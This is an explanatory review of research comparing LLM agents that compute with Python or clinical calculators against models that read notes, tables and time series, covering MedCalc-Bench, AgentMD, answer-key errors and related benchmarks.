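Many medical calculations are worth preparing carefully in advance because clinicians repeat them for thousands of patients. For example, a risk score estimates a patient's chance of a stroke, and a dosing formula converts a dose of one drug into an equivalent dose of another. These calculations are good for comparing agents that compute an answer with models that only read the notes, because the formula is fixed, the inputs are in the patient's notes, and anyone with the right inputs can check the answer exactly. An agent that runs a whole clinical data analysis must also choose a statistical method, but for these calculations experts have already chosen the formula.

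For example, the Cockcroft-Gault equation estimates how fast the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood:

$$\text{clearance} = \frac{(140 - \text{age}) \times \text{weight} \times s}{72 \times \text{creatinine}}$$

The factor $s$ is 1 for men and 0.85 for women. One set of notes describes an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.4 mg/dL, which gives a clearance of about 25.2 mL per minute. The arithmetic is easy, but the question specifies different weights for different patients: an adjusted weight for overweight patients, the lower of actual and ideal weight for patients of normal weight, and the actual weight for underweight patients. This man is 163 cm tall, so his body mass index is about 18.1, which makes him underweight and 48 kg the right input.

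Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, write such a calculation as two stages:

$$x_i = f(C, q_i), \qquad y = g(x_1, \dots, x_m)$$

Here $f$ is the step of reading the notes $C$ to answer a question $q_i$ about each input, and $g$ is the published rule that turns the inputs into a score $y$. An agent with a calculator leaves $g$ to software, but the model still has to do $f$ and often has to choose the calculator.

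### The first large benchmark

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,047 questions for 55 popular calculators from MDCalc, a website that clinicians use. Of these calculators, 36 are equations with 1 to 7 inputs, and 19 are scores that add up points for 3 to 31 criteria. Answers from most equations had to be within 5% of the correct value, while scores and dates had to match exactly.

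GPT-4 did best, getting 20.8% of the questions right when it wrote only an answer, 37.9% when it reasoned in text first, and 50.9% when the prompt also included a worked example for the same calculator. The team sorted the errors by whether the formula, the inputs or the arithmetic went wrong first. Without a worked example, more than half of every model's errors began with the wrong formula or rule. Classifying errors this way undercounts arithmetic errors, because a model that uses the wrong formula may also miscalculate it.

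Final answers can also be right by luck. A small mistake can leave the answer within the 5% margin, and two mistakes in a points-based score can cancel out. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) graded the formula, inputs and arithmetic separately on a cleaned version of the benchmark, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

### Knowing the formula and doing the arithmetic

A clinical calculator supplies the formula and does the arithmetic. Goodell and colleagues (2025) compared calculators with tools that do only one of these. Ahn (2026) reports in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* that task-specific calculators reduced wrong answers from 88% to 16% for agents based on Meta's LLaMA models, and from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on GPT models. Retrieval alone and a code interpreter alone both did less well. The model still has to do the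 arithmetic after retrieving a formula, and it still has to remember the formula when using a code interpreter.

Even with calculators, the LLaMA agents made more than three times as many errors as the GPT agents. The difference presumably comes from how the agents chose the calculator and filled in its inputs.

GPT-4's results on MedCalc-Bench suggest that the formula and the arithmetic mattered about equally for that model. It scored 37.9% with reasoning alone. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) lists a published score of 48.5% with code but no worked example, a gain of about 11 points. A worked example added 13 points to the reasoning-only score.

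Krohn-Grimberghe also gave two mid-range models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI an "open-book" test, in which the prompt included the calculator's formula, inputs and scoring rules.

| Model | Questions | Ordinary prompt | Formula in the prompt | Formula and step-by-step guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 1,100 | 51.9% | 81.5% | 82.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 275 | 36.0% | 85.5% | 84.0% |

Krohn-Grimberghe uses these and later results to attribute about 30 points of the benchmark's difficulty to recalling formulas, 5 to 13 to arithmetic and 3 to 5 to extracting inputs. The first figure has the best support, but part of it has little to do with medical knowledge, because some scores exist in several versions and the model could see from the supplied formula which one the benchmark used. The split between arithmetic and extraction is much less certain. Both models could run Python, and GLM-4.6V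 may have done so without being told to. The arithmetic figure also comes from a comparison with GPT-5.2-Thinking, a stronger model that is probably better at reading notes.

### AgentMD: calculators from research abstracts

Goodell and colleagues' approach needs someone to build a calculator for each task. *AgentMD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to build them instead. It searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for abstracts that describe risk scores, and turned the scores into 2,164 calculators with Python code and guidance on interpreting the result.

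Three annotators checked the 50 most cited calculators and 50 chosen at random. On average, they found 87.6% of the computing logic and 89.0% of the interpretations correct. The team also ran 500 unit tests, each comparing a calculator's result for one set of inputs with a hand calculation, and the results matched in 91.6% of them. The pass rate was 84.0% on 100 harder tests, many with inputs close to a cutoff, where a mistake is especially likely to put a patient in the wrong risk group.

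The annotators found no online version for 96% of the randomly chosen calculators. AgentMD therefore makes obscure scores usable, but there is often no other implementation to check them against. An abstract may also omit details given in the full article.

Jin and colleagues then tested the agent on RiskQA, a set of 350 multiple-choice questions. The agent had to choose a calculator, run it and interpret the result.

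| Model | Reasoning in text | AgentMD | Chose the intended calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 54.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4 | 40.9% | 87.7% | 82.3% |

GPT-4, the stronger model, gained about twice as much from the calculators as GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 chose from the top ten results of a medical search system, and it would have picked the intended calculator more often by always taking the first result, which was the intended one 72.3% of the time. GPT-4 answered correctly more often than it chose the intended calculator, so some of its correct answers came from a different one. The models also had a hard task without tools, because they had to remember scores that few people use.

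Real notes from an emergency department at Yale were more difficult. Physicians reviewed 80 patient-calculator pairs, consisting of the five highest-risk patients for each of 16 calculators. Among patients who were at least partly eligible for the calculator, they rated 52.3% of the calculations correct and 28.5% partly correct. The HEART score, which estimates the risk of a serious cardiac event, was one of the two worst because AgentMD made wrong assumptions about missing values. Mistakes that exaggerate risk may be overrepresented because the review included only the highest-risk patients.

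A correctly calculated score can still predict poorly. In another hospital's records, 113 of the 604 calculators that could be compared with GPT-4's own predictions were better than GPT-4 at predicting which patients would die in hospital. Many of the others were probably designed to predict something else.

### When the calculator is wrong

Krohn-Grimberghe checked MedCalc-Bench's 55 calculators against clinical sources and fixed more than 20 errors. One program looked for a field called "liver_diease", so its comorbidity score gave patients no points for liver disease. Another used a factor of 0.13 instead of 2.4 to convert fentanyl patches to an equivalent dose of morphine, which made the result about 18 times too small. A third transposed two digits of bilirubin's molecular weight, an error that is much harder to notice because it changes a unit conversion by only about 6%. A few of the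 fixes are arguably updates, such as replacing the liver score MELD-Na with the newer MELD 3.0.

A model that calculates in text may make a mistake with one patient and not the next, while a faulty calculator repeats its mistake for every patient the faulty line applies to. Ahn warns that an agent connected to an inaccurate tool can quickly spread the tool's errors. But correcting the faulty line fixes every later result, and a second program written independently from the same source may reveal the fault.

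Testing a calculator on a few patients can miss a rule that rarely applies. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) have GPT-5.5 write each calculator in Python from a published rule. Software tests it on eight random examples, and the model can revise it up to four times. If a rule affects 5% of patients, there is a 66% chance ($0.95^8$) that none of the eight examples involves it. The tests also compare the calculator with the benchmark's answers, so a wrong benchmark answer could lead the model to change correct code.

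Sometimes the rule depends on the date and place. Under older US guidance, doctors multiplied methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12 to get the morphine equivalent. The current factor is 4.7. A daily dose of 70 mg is equivalent to 840 mg of morphine under the older rule and 329 mg under the current one. Ye and colleagues note that some states' guidelines still reflect the older rule, so a calculator should show which version it uses.

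### Wrong inputs in the answer key

To produce MedCalc-Bench's own answers, GPT-4 extracted inputs from the notes and programs calculated the results, which is the division of work that this design recommends. Medical professionals checked the inputs, but many errors remained.

Ye and colleagues looked for wrong answers in the test set by having Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate them with web search and Python, without access to the originals. They ran it five times per question and generally kept a result if at least four runs agreed, which gave answers to 887 questions. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and the model labelled another 66 as impossible to calculate from the notes. At least 27% of the full test set was therefore probably wrong.

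Three physicians then worked out answers to 50 of the most disputed questions. They agreed with the new answer in 37 cases and the original in 10. The new answers are clearly better than the originals but still imperfect as a standard, because five runs of one model can share the same misreading.

One patient's notes listed sodium of 136, chloride of 101 and bicarbonate of 5. The question asked for the anion gap, a measure used to investigate acid in the blood, corrected for the protein albumin. The uncorrected gap is 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, and the usual correction adds 2.5 × (4 − albumin). GPT-4 had extracted an albumin level of 17.1 g/dL, so the program calculated

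$$30 + 2.5 \times (4 - 17.1) = -2.75$$

The arithmetic is correct, but the 17.1 used as the albumin level was the patient's hemoglobin. An albumin level that high is physically impossible, and the notes did not contain the patient's actual level, so the right response was to abstain.

In another case, the program corrected a patient's sodium for high blood sugar when the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. It had the right inputs and applied the formula correctly, but the formula was for a different condition.

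These errors also affect models that train on the benchmark. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of the small model Qwen3-8B, the first with the original answers as its target and the second with the new ones. On the 50 questions that physicians had answered, the first copy averaged 38.4% and the second 51.9%.

### How much newer models gain

The faulty answers made newer models look worse than they were. In February 2026, Ye and colleagues gave four frontier models web search and code execution. On the 887 questions, the models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new ones. Some of that rise may come from similarities between the models, since another model with the same kinds of tools produced the new answers.

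They also tested two Claude models on different versions of the benchmark. All the runs in the table had Python.

| Model | Original version | With web search | Revised version 1.2 | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.7% | 53.3% | 65.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.6% | 61.2% | 80.5% | 82.1% |

Letting the Claude models look up formulas through web search changed their scores by at most about four points, whereas putting the formula in the prompt had raised the GLM models' scores by 30 to 50 points. The most likely explanation is that the Claude models already remembered most of these popular formulas. They may also have seldom searched, or found a different version of a formula from the one the benchmark uses. The benchmark's versions contain largely different questions, so the difference in scores between them isn't only due to better answers.

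The highest accuracy estimate is 94.7%, for GPT-5.2-Thinking. Krohn-Grimberghe gave the model the formula, web search and other tools on the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V had got wrong, and it answered 140 correctly. The estimate assumes that it would also correctly answer every question that GLM-4.6V got right. Of its 58 errors, 29 were probably the model's own, 19 were due to faults in the benchmark, and 10 had unclear causes.

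Neither study ran its frontier models without tools, so it is uncertain how much tools still help the strongest models. The benefit has probably shrunk for popular calculators, because the models know more formulas and calculate better. Smaller models still gain a lot. Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only to fill in a calculator's input form, and left the rest to programs that GPT-5.5 had written. This approach scored 86.7% on a corrected version of the benchmark. That was 24 points above the best result from prompting with one worked example, and 17 points above Qwen3-8B trained to answer directly.

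Their extractor got 97.47% of the individual inputs right. The 55 calculators have 328 required inputs, or about six each. If errors were independent, all six inputs to a question would be right about 86% of the time ($0.9747^6$), which is close to the system's actual score. This estimate is rough, since not every wrong input changes the answer, but it shows how a small error rate in extraction can account for most of the remaining failures. Zhong and colleagues also trace these failures mainly to extraction and to the benchmark's rules for formatting answers.

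### Choosing the calculator and finding the inputs

Most MedCalc-Bench questions name the calculator, but a busy doctor might not. *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support* (Wan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested the choice of calculator separately, with multiple-choice questions about 35 calculators. On a sample of 100 questions, two human annotators averaged 79.5% and OpenAI's o1, the best of nine models, scored 66.0%, though the margins of error overlap slightly. About half of the best models' mistakes were comprehension errors about the question or the case, and only 7.1% came from gaps in knowledge about the calculators.

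*MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains questions that state a clinical goal, such as assessing a patient's risks of stroke and bleeding before treatment, and the agent must work out that this requires two scores. In other cases, one calculator takes another's result as input. MedRaC, an earlier system that looks up formulas and runs them in Python, failed completely on these nested cases because it could not find the formulas without the calculators' names.

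Their own agent checks that every input is present and has the right type, an allowed value and the right unit. These checks would not have caught the false albumin level, because laboratories report albumin and hemoglobin in the same unit. The last step, which compares the inputs with the original notes, might have caught it. On questions that need several calculators, their agent's final scores were 22% more accurate than those of a ReAct agent, the best alternative.

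The most realistic test, *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), also removes the notes. It gave models 118 vaguely worded tasks, along with web search, Python and a hospital database to search with SQL. For each model, the table shows the average percentages of required calculators chosen, required inputs found and calculator results that were correct.

| Model | Calculators chosen | Inputs found | Correct results | Python calls per task | Web searches per task |
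|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.7 | 71.1 | 33.9 | 3.93 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 59.8 | 53.1 | 26.7 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9 | 19.3 | 1.0 | 3.41 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.0 | 9.3 | 3.1 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| CalcMate-4B | 57.0 | 71.1 | 15.0 | 7.32 | 8.16 |

Claude Opus 4.5, the best model, got only a third of its results right. Missing data explain many of the errors. If a model has a 71% chance of finding each input, it will find all three inputs of a simple calculator only 36% of the time. Some choices marked wrong may also be defensible, because GPT-5 drafted the expected sequence of calculators and people then reviewed it.

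Zhu and colleagues criticize the models for rarely using Python, but there is no clear sign in the table that using it more would be enough. GPT-5 almost never ran code and still did far better than Llama 3.1 70B, which ran it more than three times per task. The team also trained Qwen3-4B to plan its work, look up each calculator and compute with code, and called the result CalcMate-4B. Training raised the share of inputs it found from 9% to 71%, level with Claude Opus 4.5, but only 15% of its results were correct.

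## Tables and time series: computing compared with reading

To measure how much computation helps, a study should give the same model the same questions about the same data and change only whether the model can compute. Few studies do this. The studies of clinical calculators mostly ran frontier models only with tools. Other studies use the same model in both conditions but give it different data. A model that only reads the data may get the first few hundred rows of a table, or rounded numbers, while a program works on the complete file. Output limits also matter, because a reading model must do all its working in text and a low limit can stop it halfway.

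### Taking away only the arithmetic

Ferguson, Bundy and Nuamah (2025) come close to this standard in *Exploring the Meta-level Reasoning of Large Language Models*. They ask multi-hop questions, which take several dependent steps, about World Bank statistics. To answer which country in Western Europe had the highest secondary school enrolment in 2017, for example, the model has to find the right statistic, look up its code and the codes of the countries, fetch a value for each country and compare the values.

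The models had seven tools for fetching data and 13 for arithmetic and comparisons. In a second run, the team removed the arithmetic tools, so the models had to calculate in text. Qwen3-32B, the most accurate model, got 84% of the questions right with all the tools and about 10 percentage points fewer without the arithmetic tools. It got 16% wrong even when software did the arithmetic, so other mistakes caused more wrong answers than arithmetic did. The team's conclusion that language models are still "severely limited at basic mathematical tasks" is therefore too strong, at least for Qwen3-32B.

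To look for those mistakes, the team listed the tool calls that each question requires and compared them with the calls the models made.

| Model | Correct answers | Share of its calls that the question required | Share of the required calls that it made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84% | 90% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 77% | 88% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 70% | 79% | 81% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60% | 76% | 66% |
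| Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 33% | 28% |

Llama did worse than a model with less than a tenth of its parameters, mainly because it invented codes for the statistics and then used them in its lookups. No model invented data values. Many of the other missing calls were for sums that a model did in text, despite instructions in the prompt to use a tool. The measure is slightly harsh, since a model that adds and then divides loses points for not calling `mean`.

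An older paper, *Transforming Wearable Data into Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents* (Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2024), found a much larger gap on 4,000 questions about synthetic fitness-tracker records, such as how many days out of the last seven the user had walked more than 5,000 steps. Google's Gemini Ultra 1.0 got 22% right when it read the records as a table in its prompt and 74% when it wrote a single program. As an agent that could run code, look at the result and try again, it got 84%.

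The records cover about a month per user, so the reading model did not have to search a huge file. But the test favored computing, because experts had written the question templates as short lines of code and answers had to match to two digits. The model also dates from early 2024, and the gap is probably much smaller now. However, *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, which describes later work, still calls numerical reasoning over time series unreliable.

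### When the reading model can't see the whole table

Jin and colleagues, who built VeriGraph, also tested five ordinary models with and without Python. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three benchmarks.

| Model | DABench, reading | DABench, Python | DSBench, reading | DSBench, Python | TableBench, reading | TableBench, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 36.6 | 89.5 | 30.7 | 53.1 | 74.0 | 74.4 |
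| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 32.3 | 86.8 | 25.8 | 44.8 | 72.6 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.5 | 80.9 | 14.7 | 44.5 | 66.6 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.6 | 84.8 | 29.8 | 56.4 | 70.0 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 26.5 | 83.7 | 26.7 | 47.2 | 69.4 | 63.5 |

DABench asks for things like averages and filtered totals from a single data file. The large gains there combine the benefit of computing with the benefit of having the whole file, and there is no way to separate the two. The reading models received each file as text cut to 20,000 characters, with no more than 60,000 characters in all. At 50 characters a row, 20,000 characters hold 400 rows, and a model can't give the right mean of a 10,000-row file from 400 rows. The problem is worse on DSBench, where a task has several related tables, often with tens of thousands of rows.

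TableBench is a better test because each question comes with one small table. Python made almost no difference to Opus and GPT-5.2 there, and the other three models lost 3 to 10 points. Four of the five models did worse with Python even on the numerical questions, where Sonnet's score fell from 85.4% to 72.1%.

The most likely cause is another difference in what the models could see. The software cut every tool result to 1,200 characters, so an agent that printed the table saw only a small piece at a time, while the reading model had the whole table in its prompt. An agent can easily write a correct filter for a column whose odd labels it has never seen. Jin and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but a run with a higher cap would settle it.

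In the fourth benchmark, models write research reports, which a language model grades for content from 0 to 5. All five models scored lower with Python, and Opus's score fell from 4.68 to 3.67. Jin and colleagues suggest that the grader scores free prose higher than structured output. That may explain VeriGraph's low score, but the ordinary agents could write free prose too. A grade for a whole report is also poor evidence about whether its numbers are right.

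### Tables with errors and irregular layouts

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, tested two versions of each model. Both received the complete table, but only one could run Python. Most of the 313 tables contained planted faults, such as missing values, impossible values or inconsistent formats.

| Model | Reading | With Python |
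|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 49.8% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 27.2% | 56.9% |
| Qwen Plus | 11.8% | 54.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 4.5% | 41.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 44.4% | 32.6% |

The comparison still isn't quite even. The Python version could use up to five responses, while the reading version normally gave one. DeepSeek also ran with its thinking mode off, which probably hurts a model more when it has to do the arithmetic itself.

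For 154 of the questions, human reviewers worked out how to repair the table, by correcting values where the table supported a correction and removing rows where it didn't. The researchers then ran three models on the original and the repaired tables.

| Model | Original, reading | Original, Python | Repaired, reading | Repaired, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 16.2% | 46.8% | 29.2% | 98.1% |
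| GPT-5 Mini | 18.8% | 47.4% | 37.0% | 97.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 35.7% | 25.3% | 67.5% | 92.9% |

Computing is far more accurate than reading when the tables are clean. The models with Python got more than half the questions wrong on the original tables, but made almost no mistakes after the tables were repaired. The reading models also improved, but much less, because they still had to do the calculation themselves.

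Oddly, MiniMax scored ten points lower with Python on the original tables but 25 points higher on the repaired ones. In a related task from the same study, 207 of its 900 submissions with Python were invalid, compared with 8 of 900 when it read the table. The answer format can't have been its only problem, because it reached 92.9%. Perhaps it used up its five responses investigating the faults before it could answer.

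Irregular layouts can cause more trouble for code than faulty values do. On *SciTaRC* (2026), which uses tables from scientific papers, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 69.3% of questions correctly by reasoning in text but only 36.1% when it had to write a program. A program applies one rule to a whole column, whereas a reader can interpret each cell separately, including one that holds two numbers or a footnote mark. This result weakens the case for leaving the table out of the prompt, as *SleuthBench* (2026) does because models are unreliable even at looking up a cell. Leaving it out may be sensible for the benchmark's 1,000-row tables, but not for every table.

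The benefit also varies by model on scientific measurements. *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026) tested models on spectra from condensed matter physics and found that Claude Opus and Sonnet 4.5 did much better with code, while Qwen3's results barely changed.

### Time series: reading, code or both

Most of these studies compare two versions of a model, but *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) compares three. The first has the series as text in its prompt and answers in one turn. The second never gets that text, but it can write Python to query the series, look at the output and write more. The third has both the text and Python. It differs from the first only in having code and from the second only in having the raw numbers, so the design can separate the effects of the two.

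The researchers used two multiple-choice tests. TimeSeriesExam, which was also used in the TS-Agent experiments, has 746 questions. TSFU (Time Series Feature Understanding) has 2,000 questions about features such as trend, seasonality and volatility. The researchers chose two open models so they could study the full reasoning, which commercial providers usually hide.

| Test and model | Guessing | Reading | Code only | Both |
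|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSeriesExam, gpt-oss-120b | 40.1% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 78.0% |
| TimeSeriesExam, Qwen3-Next-80B | 40.1% | 63.5% | 56.4% | 68.1% |
| TSFU, gpt-oss-120b | 29.3% | 55.6% | 63.0% | 65.6% |

Qwen has no TSFU result because it kept producing very long chains of reasoning on that test.

Giving code to a model that already had the numbers raised accuracy by 12.7, 4.6 and 10.0 points in the three rows, while giving the numbers to a model that already had code raised it by 7.6, 11.7 and 2.6 points. Qwen gained more from seeing the data than from being able to compute on it. The paper concludes that code access "consistently improves accuracy", but this is true only of models that can also see the series. With code alone, Qwen scored seven points lower than when it only read the numbers, which Rechtorík and colleagues attribute to weak coding.

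For gpt-oss-120b, reading also took far more output than using code, but Qwen's outputs were long in all three versions. The table gives the average number of output tokens per question and, in brackets, the share of answers that hit the limit.

| Test and model | Reading | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSeriesExam, gpt-oss-120b | 13,340 (26.8%) | 4,036 (4.2%) | 4,693 (8.2%) |
| TimeSeriesExam, Qwen3-Next-80B | 15,983 (3.4%) | 11,886 (under 0.1%) | 16,730 (2.5%) |
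| TSFU, gpt-oss-120b | 7,900 (5.8%) | 4,335 (under 0.1%) | 3,719 (0.1%) |

On TimeSeriesExam, gpt-oss-120b wrote 3.3 times as much when it read the series as when it used only code. This ratio excludes the series itself, which adds tokens to the prompt in the reading and combined versions.

The 30,000-token limit may have lowered the reading version's score on TimeSeriesExam, but it doesn't explain the general result. On 26.8% of the questions, gpt-oss-120b reached the limit, and the software interrupted it and told it to answer at once. If those answers were no better than guesses, the model got about 75% of the others right, which is more than it got with code only. But the interrupted questions were probably harder, and a slightly higher limit would probably not have helped, because 30,000 tokens worked best in a preliminary test of limits from 10,000 to 40,000. On TSFU, few answers hit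 the limit, and the gap between reading and code only was wider, at 7.4 points.

The type of question made a large difference. These are some of gpt-oss-120b's scores:

| Test and question type | Reading | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSeriesExam, causality | 45.8% | 65.3% | 75.0% |
| TSFU, stationarity (do the mean and spread stay stable?) | 28.0% | 46.0% | 51.5% |
| TSFU, fat tails (are extreme values unusually common?) | 69.0% | 86.5% | 85.0% |
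| TSFU, volatility | 15.0% | 27.5% | 31.0% |
| TSFU, anomalies | 74.0% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| TimeSeriesExam, anomalies | 57.4% | 55.6% | 70.4% |
| TSFU, structural breaks (abrupt changes in behavior) | 52.0% | 44.0% | 49.5% |

Code helps most when the answer depends on a statistic over the whole series. Reading does as well or better when the answer is something that stands out, such as a spike or a sudden jump. Questions about volatility are hard for both methods. The two coding versions used rolling statistics, a reasonable measure, in every answer about volatility, but their accuracy was still about 30%. TS-Agent had the same difficulty with its dedicated volatility tool. The model can easily calculate the number, but it must then decide which pattern of volatility the number indicates.

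Neither model is a frontier model. In the TSHarness tests, the much stronger GPT-5.6-sol gained less than a smaller Qwen model did, so these results may overstate how much code would help the strongest models.

### Better strategies, wrong methods

To find out why answers went wrong, Rechtorík and colleagues had a language model judge every transcript. The judge received the whole conversation and the correct answer, then filled in a questionnaire. It first identified the strategy, such as a statistical test, curve fitting or simple arithmetic, and then looked for specific problems, of which one answer can have several.

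| Problem | Reading | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable strategy | 33% | 10% | 9% |
| Suitable strategy but wrong method | 7% | 24% | 19% |
| Misunderstood a key concept | 40% | 32% | 31% |
| Made an unsupported assumption | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Misinterpreted a result | 40% | 33% | 32% |
| Answered without enough evidence | 47% | 30% | 25% |
| Coding mistake that affected the result | – | 4% | 3% |

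A reading model has few strategies to choose from. It can compare sizes, count changes or estimate an average, but it can't realistically run a formal test for stationarity just by reading the data. When the judge marked a reading model's strategy as unsuitable, the answer was wrong 88% of the time.

Using code reduced unsuitable strategies from 33% to 10% of answers but raised wrong methods from 7% to 24%. Some of that rise is automatic, because an answer is only counted as having a wrong method if its strategy is suitable. But even among answers with a suitable strategy, the share with a wrong method rose from about 10% to 27%. The two errors combined fell only from 40% to 34% of answers. Coding mistakes were rare, and typical faults were an arbitrary cutoff that made a test too strict or a convenient measurement that missed part of the pattern.

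Models that could run code did not always rely on it. The judge found that 6.4% of the code-only answers did not rest mainly on code output, and in about half of those the model had guessed from the wording of the question. Accuracy on these answers was 42.0%. In one case, syntax errors stopped the model from calculating a correlation, so it assumed the correlation was positive.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, one of the two models under study. The researchers chose it from five candidate set-ups because it agreed best with their own labels on 36 transcripts, at 90.3%. That figure is somewhat inflated because they used the same transcripts to choose the judge and to test it. Several problems on the questionnaire are also so rare that a judge could agree with people most of the time by always ticking "no". People found the categories hard to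 apply too, as the two human annotators had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.565, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. And a judge that knows the correct answer may fault a method mainly because it led to the wrong option. The shift from wrong strategies to wrong methods is large enough to take seriously, but differences of a few points between the versions are not.

### When to show the model some raw data

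A program measures only what its code specifies. One TimeSeriesExam question asks how the period of a square wave, which jumps back and forth between two levels, changes over time. The code-only agent looked for the points where the series changed sign. It found none after point 510 of about 1,000 and concluded that the wave had stopped there. But a wave that jumps between 2 and 4 never changes sign. If the prompt had included the numbers, the agent could have checked whether they were still alternating.

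The same thing can happen with the manager's orders if someone enters the £75 order in pence, as 7,500. The filter for orders over £500 then includes it, and the agent reports four large orders with a mean of £2,407.50. The mistake is easy to see in the list 120, 540, 610, 7,500, 980, 500. An agent that receives only the count and the mean might find the mean a little high but has no particular reason to look further.

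Zhang and colleagues tested a way to combine this kind of noticing with computation. A model reads the table five times, with the rows in a different random order each time, and lists suspicious values. An agent with Python then gets the list, checks each value and calculates the answer. Qwen Plus got 57.5% of the 313 questions right with the same instructions but an empty list, and 64.9% with the full list. The agent had the table in its prompt both times, so the gain came from reading the table separately just to look for errors.

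Reading is an unreliable way to find errors, though. One pass found every relevant faulty row in 45.5% of the tables that had any, and five passes together did so in 78.7%. The five passes also flagged something in ten of 13 tables with no relevant faults. Models that only read the table missed more when the faulty rows were spread out than when they were close together, by 8 to 16 points depending on the model. The difference was only 2 to 4 points for models that could also inspect the table with Python.

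Raw data is also useful for checking a computed value. The mean of 540, 610 and 980 must lie between 540 and 980, so a model that can see the three amounts should be able to detect an error if a tool returns 71. Such checks require little skill. In Rechtorík and colleagues' study, simple arithmetic was the main strategy in about 30% of the coding agents' answers, so a reader could have estimated many of the results. TallyMem allows such checks by giving the model log excerpts along with the computed counts.

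A model given the numbers directly may skip the calculation. In the combined version, only about 5% of answers did not rest mainly on code, but those answers were right 59.3% of the time, compared with 68.8% overall.

Sixty thousand orders are too many to show the model, and a small sample catches only common problems. If six of the orders are in pence, a random sample of 100 has about a 1% chance of including one. The first 100 rows may be even worse if the orders are sorted by date and the mistakes all come from one week in June. It would make more sense to have a program pick out the largest amounts, the smallest amounts and any values in an unusual format, and show those to the model with a few ordinary rows.

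Privacy can be a reason to show the model no rows at all. Google's team lists privacy as an advantage of its health agent, because the model generally receives averages and trends instead of a person's daily records. A program can check private data for impossible values and report only how many it found.

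## Errors that remain when the computation is exact

Even if the agent has all of the customer's March orders and never makes an arithmetic mistake, some decisions remain that filtering the orders or computing a mean can't settle. The agent must decide whether "over 500" includes the order for exactly £500 and whether a cancelled order counts. It must also decide whether a mean is a fair summary of three orders when one is much larger than the others and the median, £610, is £100 below the mean. Then someone has to work out what the figures imply, for instance that this customer deserves a discount, and decide whether to offer one.

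Mistakes about the question itself are common. Specification errors, for example, made up about half of TallyMem's mistakes. According to Zhang, agents that translate questions into SQL can make assumptions without telling the user, and often drop clarifying questions they had already identified. Zhang expects misread intent to become the main remaining source of error once data systems report the conditions of their results, but presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

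### Choosing what to measure

*SleuthBench* tests whether a model can choose a suitable method. Its developers take a public table, such as bike rentals or house prices, and plant one pattern in it. For example, they might change the rental counts so that they peak at a middle value of one column. One program checks that the pattern is measurable in the edited table, and another calculates the correct answer. Remembering the original table doesn't give a model the answer, because the original lacks the planted pattern.

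Eight of the 17 question types concern data quality, such as which label in a column really means "unknown". The other nine concern how columns affect an outcome, such as which two columns have a strong effect in combination. Six models each used Python to answer 140 questions about 1,000-row tables. In a second run, the models could also retrieve statistics the developers had computed beforehand.

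| Model | Data quality, Python | Effects on an outcome, Python | Effects on an outcome, Python and prepared statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.5% | 51.6% | 82.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.5% | 45.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.9% | 34.4% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.2% | 29.7% | 65.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.6% | 18.8% | 53.1% |
| All six | 83.8% | 41.9% | 68.0% |

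The models did about equally well on data quality, but their scores on effects ranged from 19% to 72%. One of GPT-5.6 Luna's errors shows how an exact calculation can mislead. In a table of road traffic, the developers had planted a joint effect of month and temperature. Luna compared several measures of how strongly pairs of columns interact, including mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another), and chose month and weather description instead. The 12 months and 28 weather descriptions make 336 possible combinations, so the table's 1,000 rows average about three per combination. With so few rows in each, chance differences can look like a strong pattern unless the analyst corrects for them, and the developers suggest that this may explain the error. Models that analysed time series with code had similar trouble, often picking a suitable kind of test but applying it wrongly.

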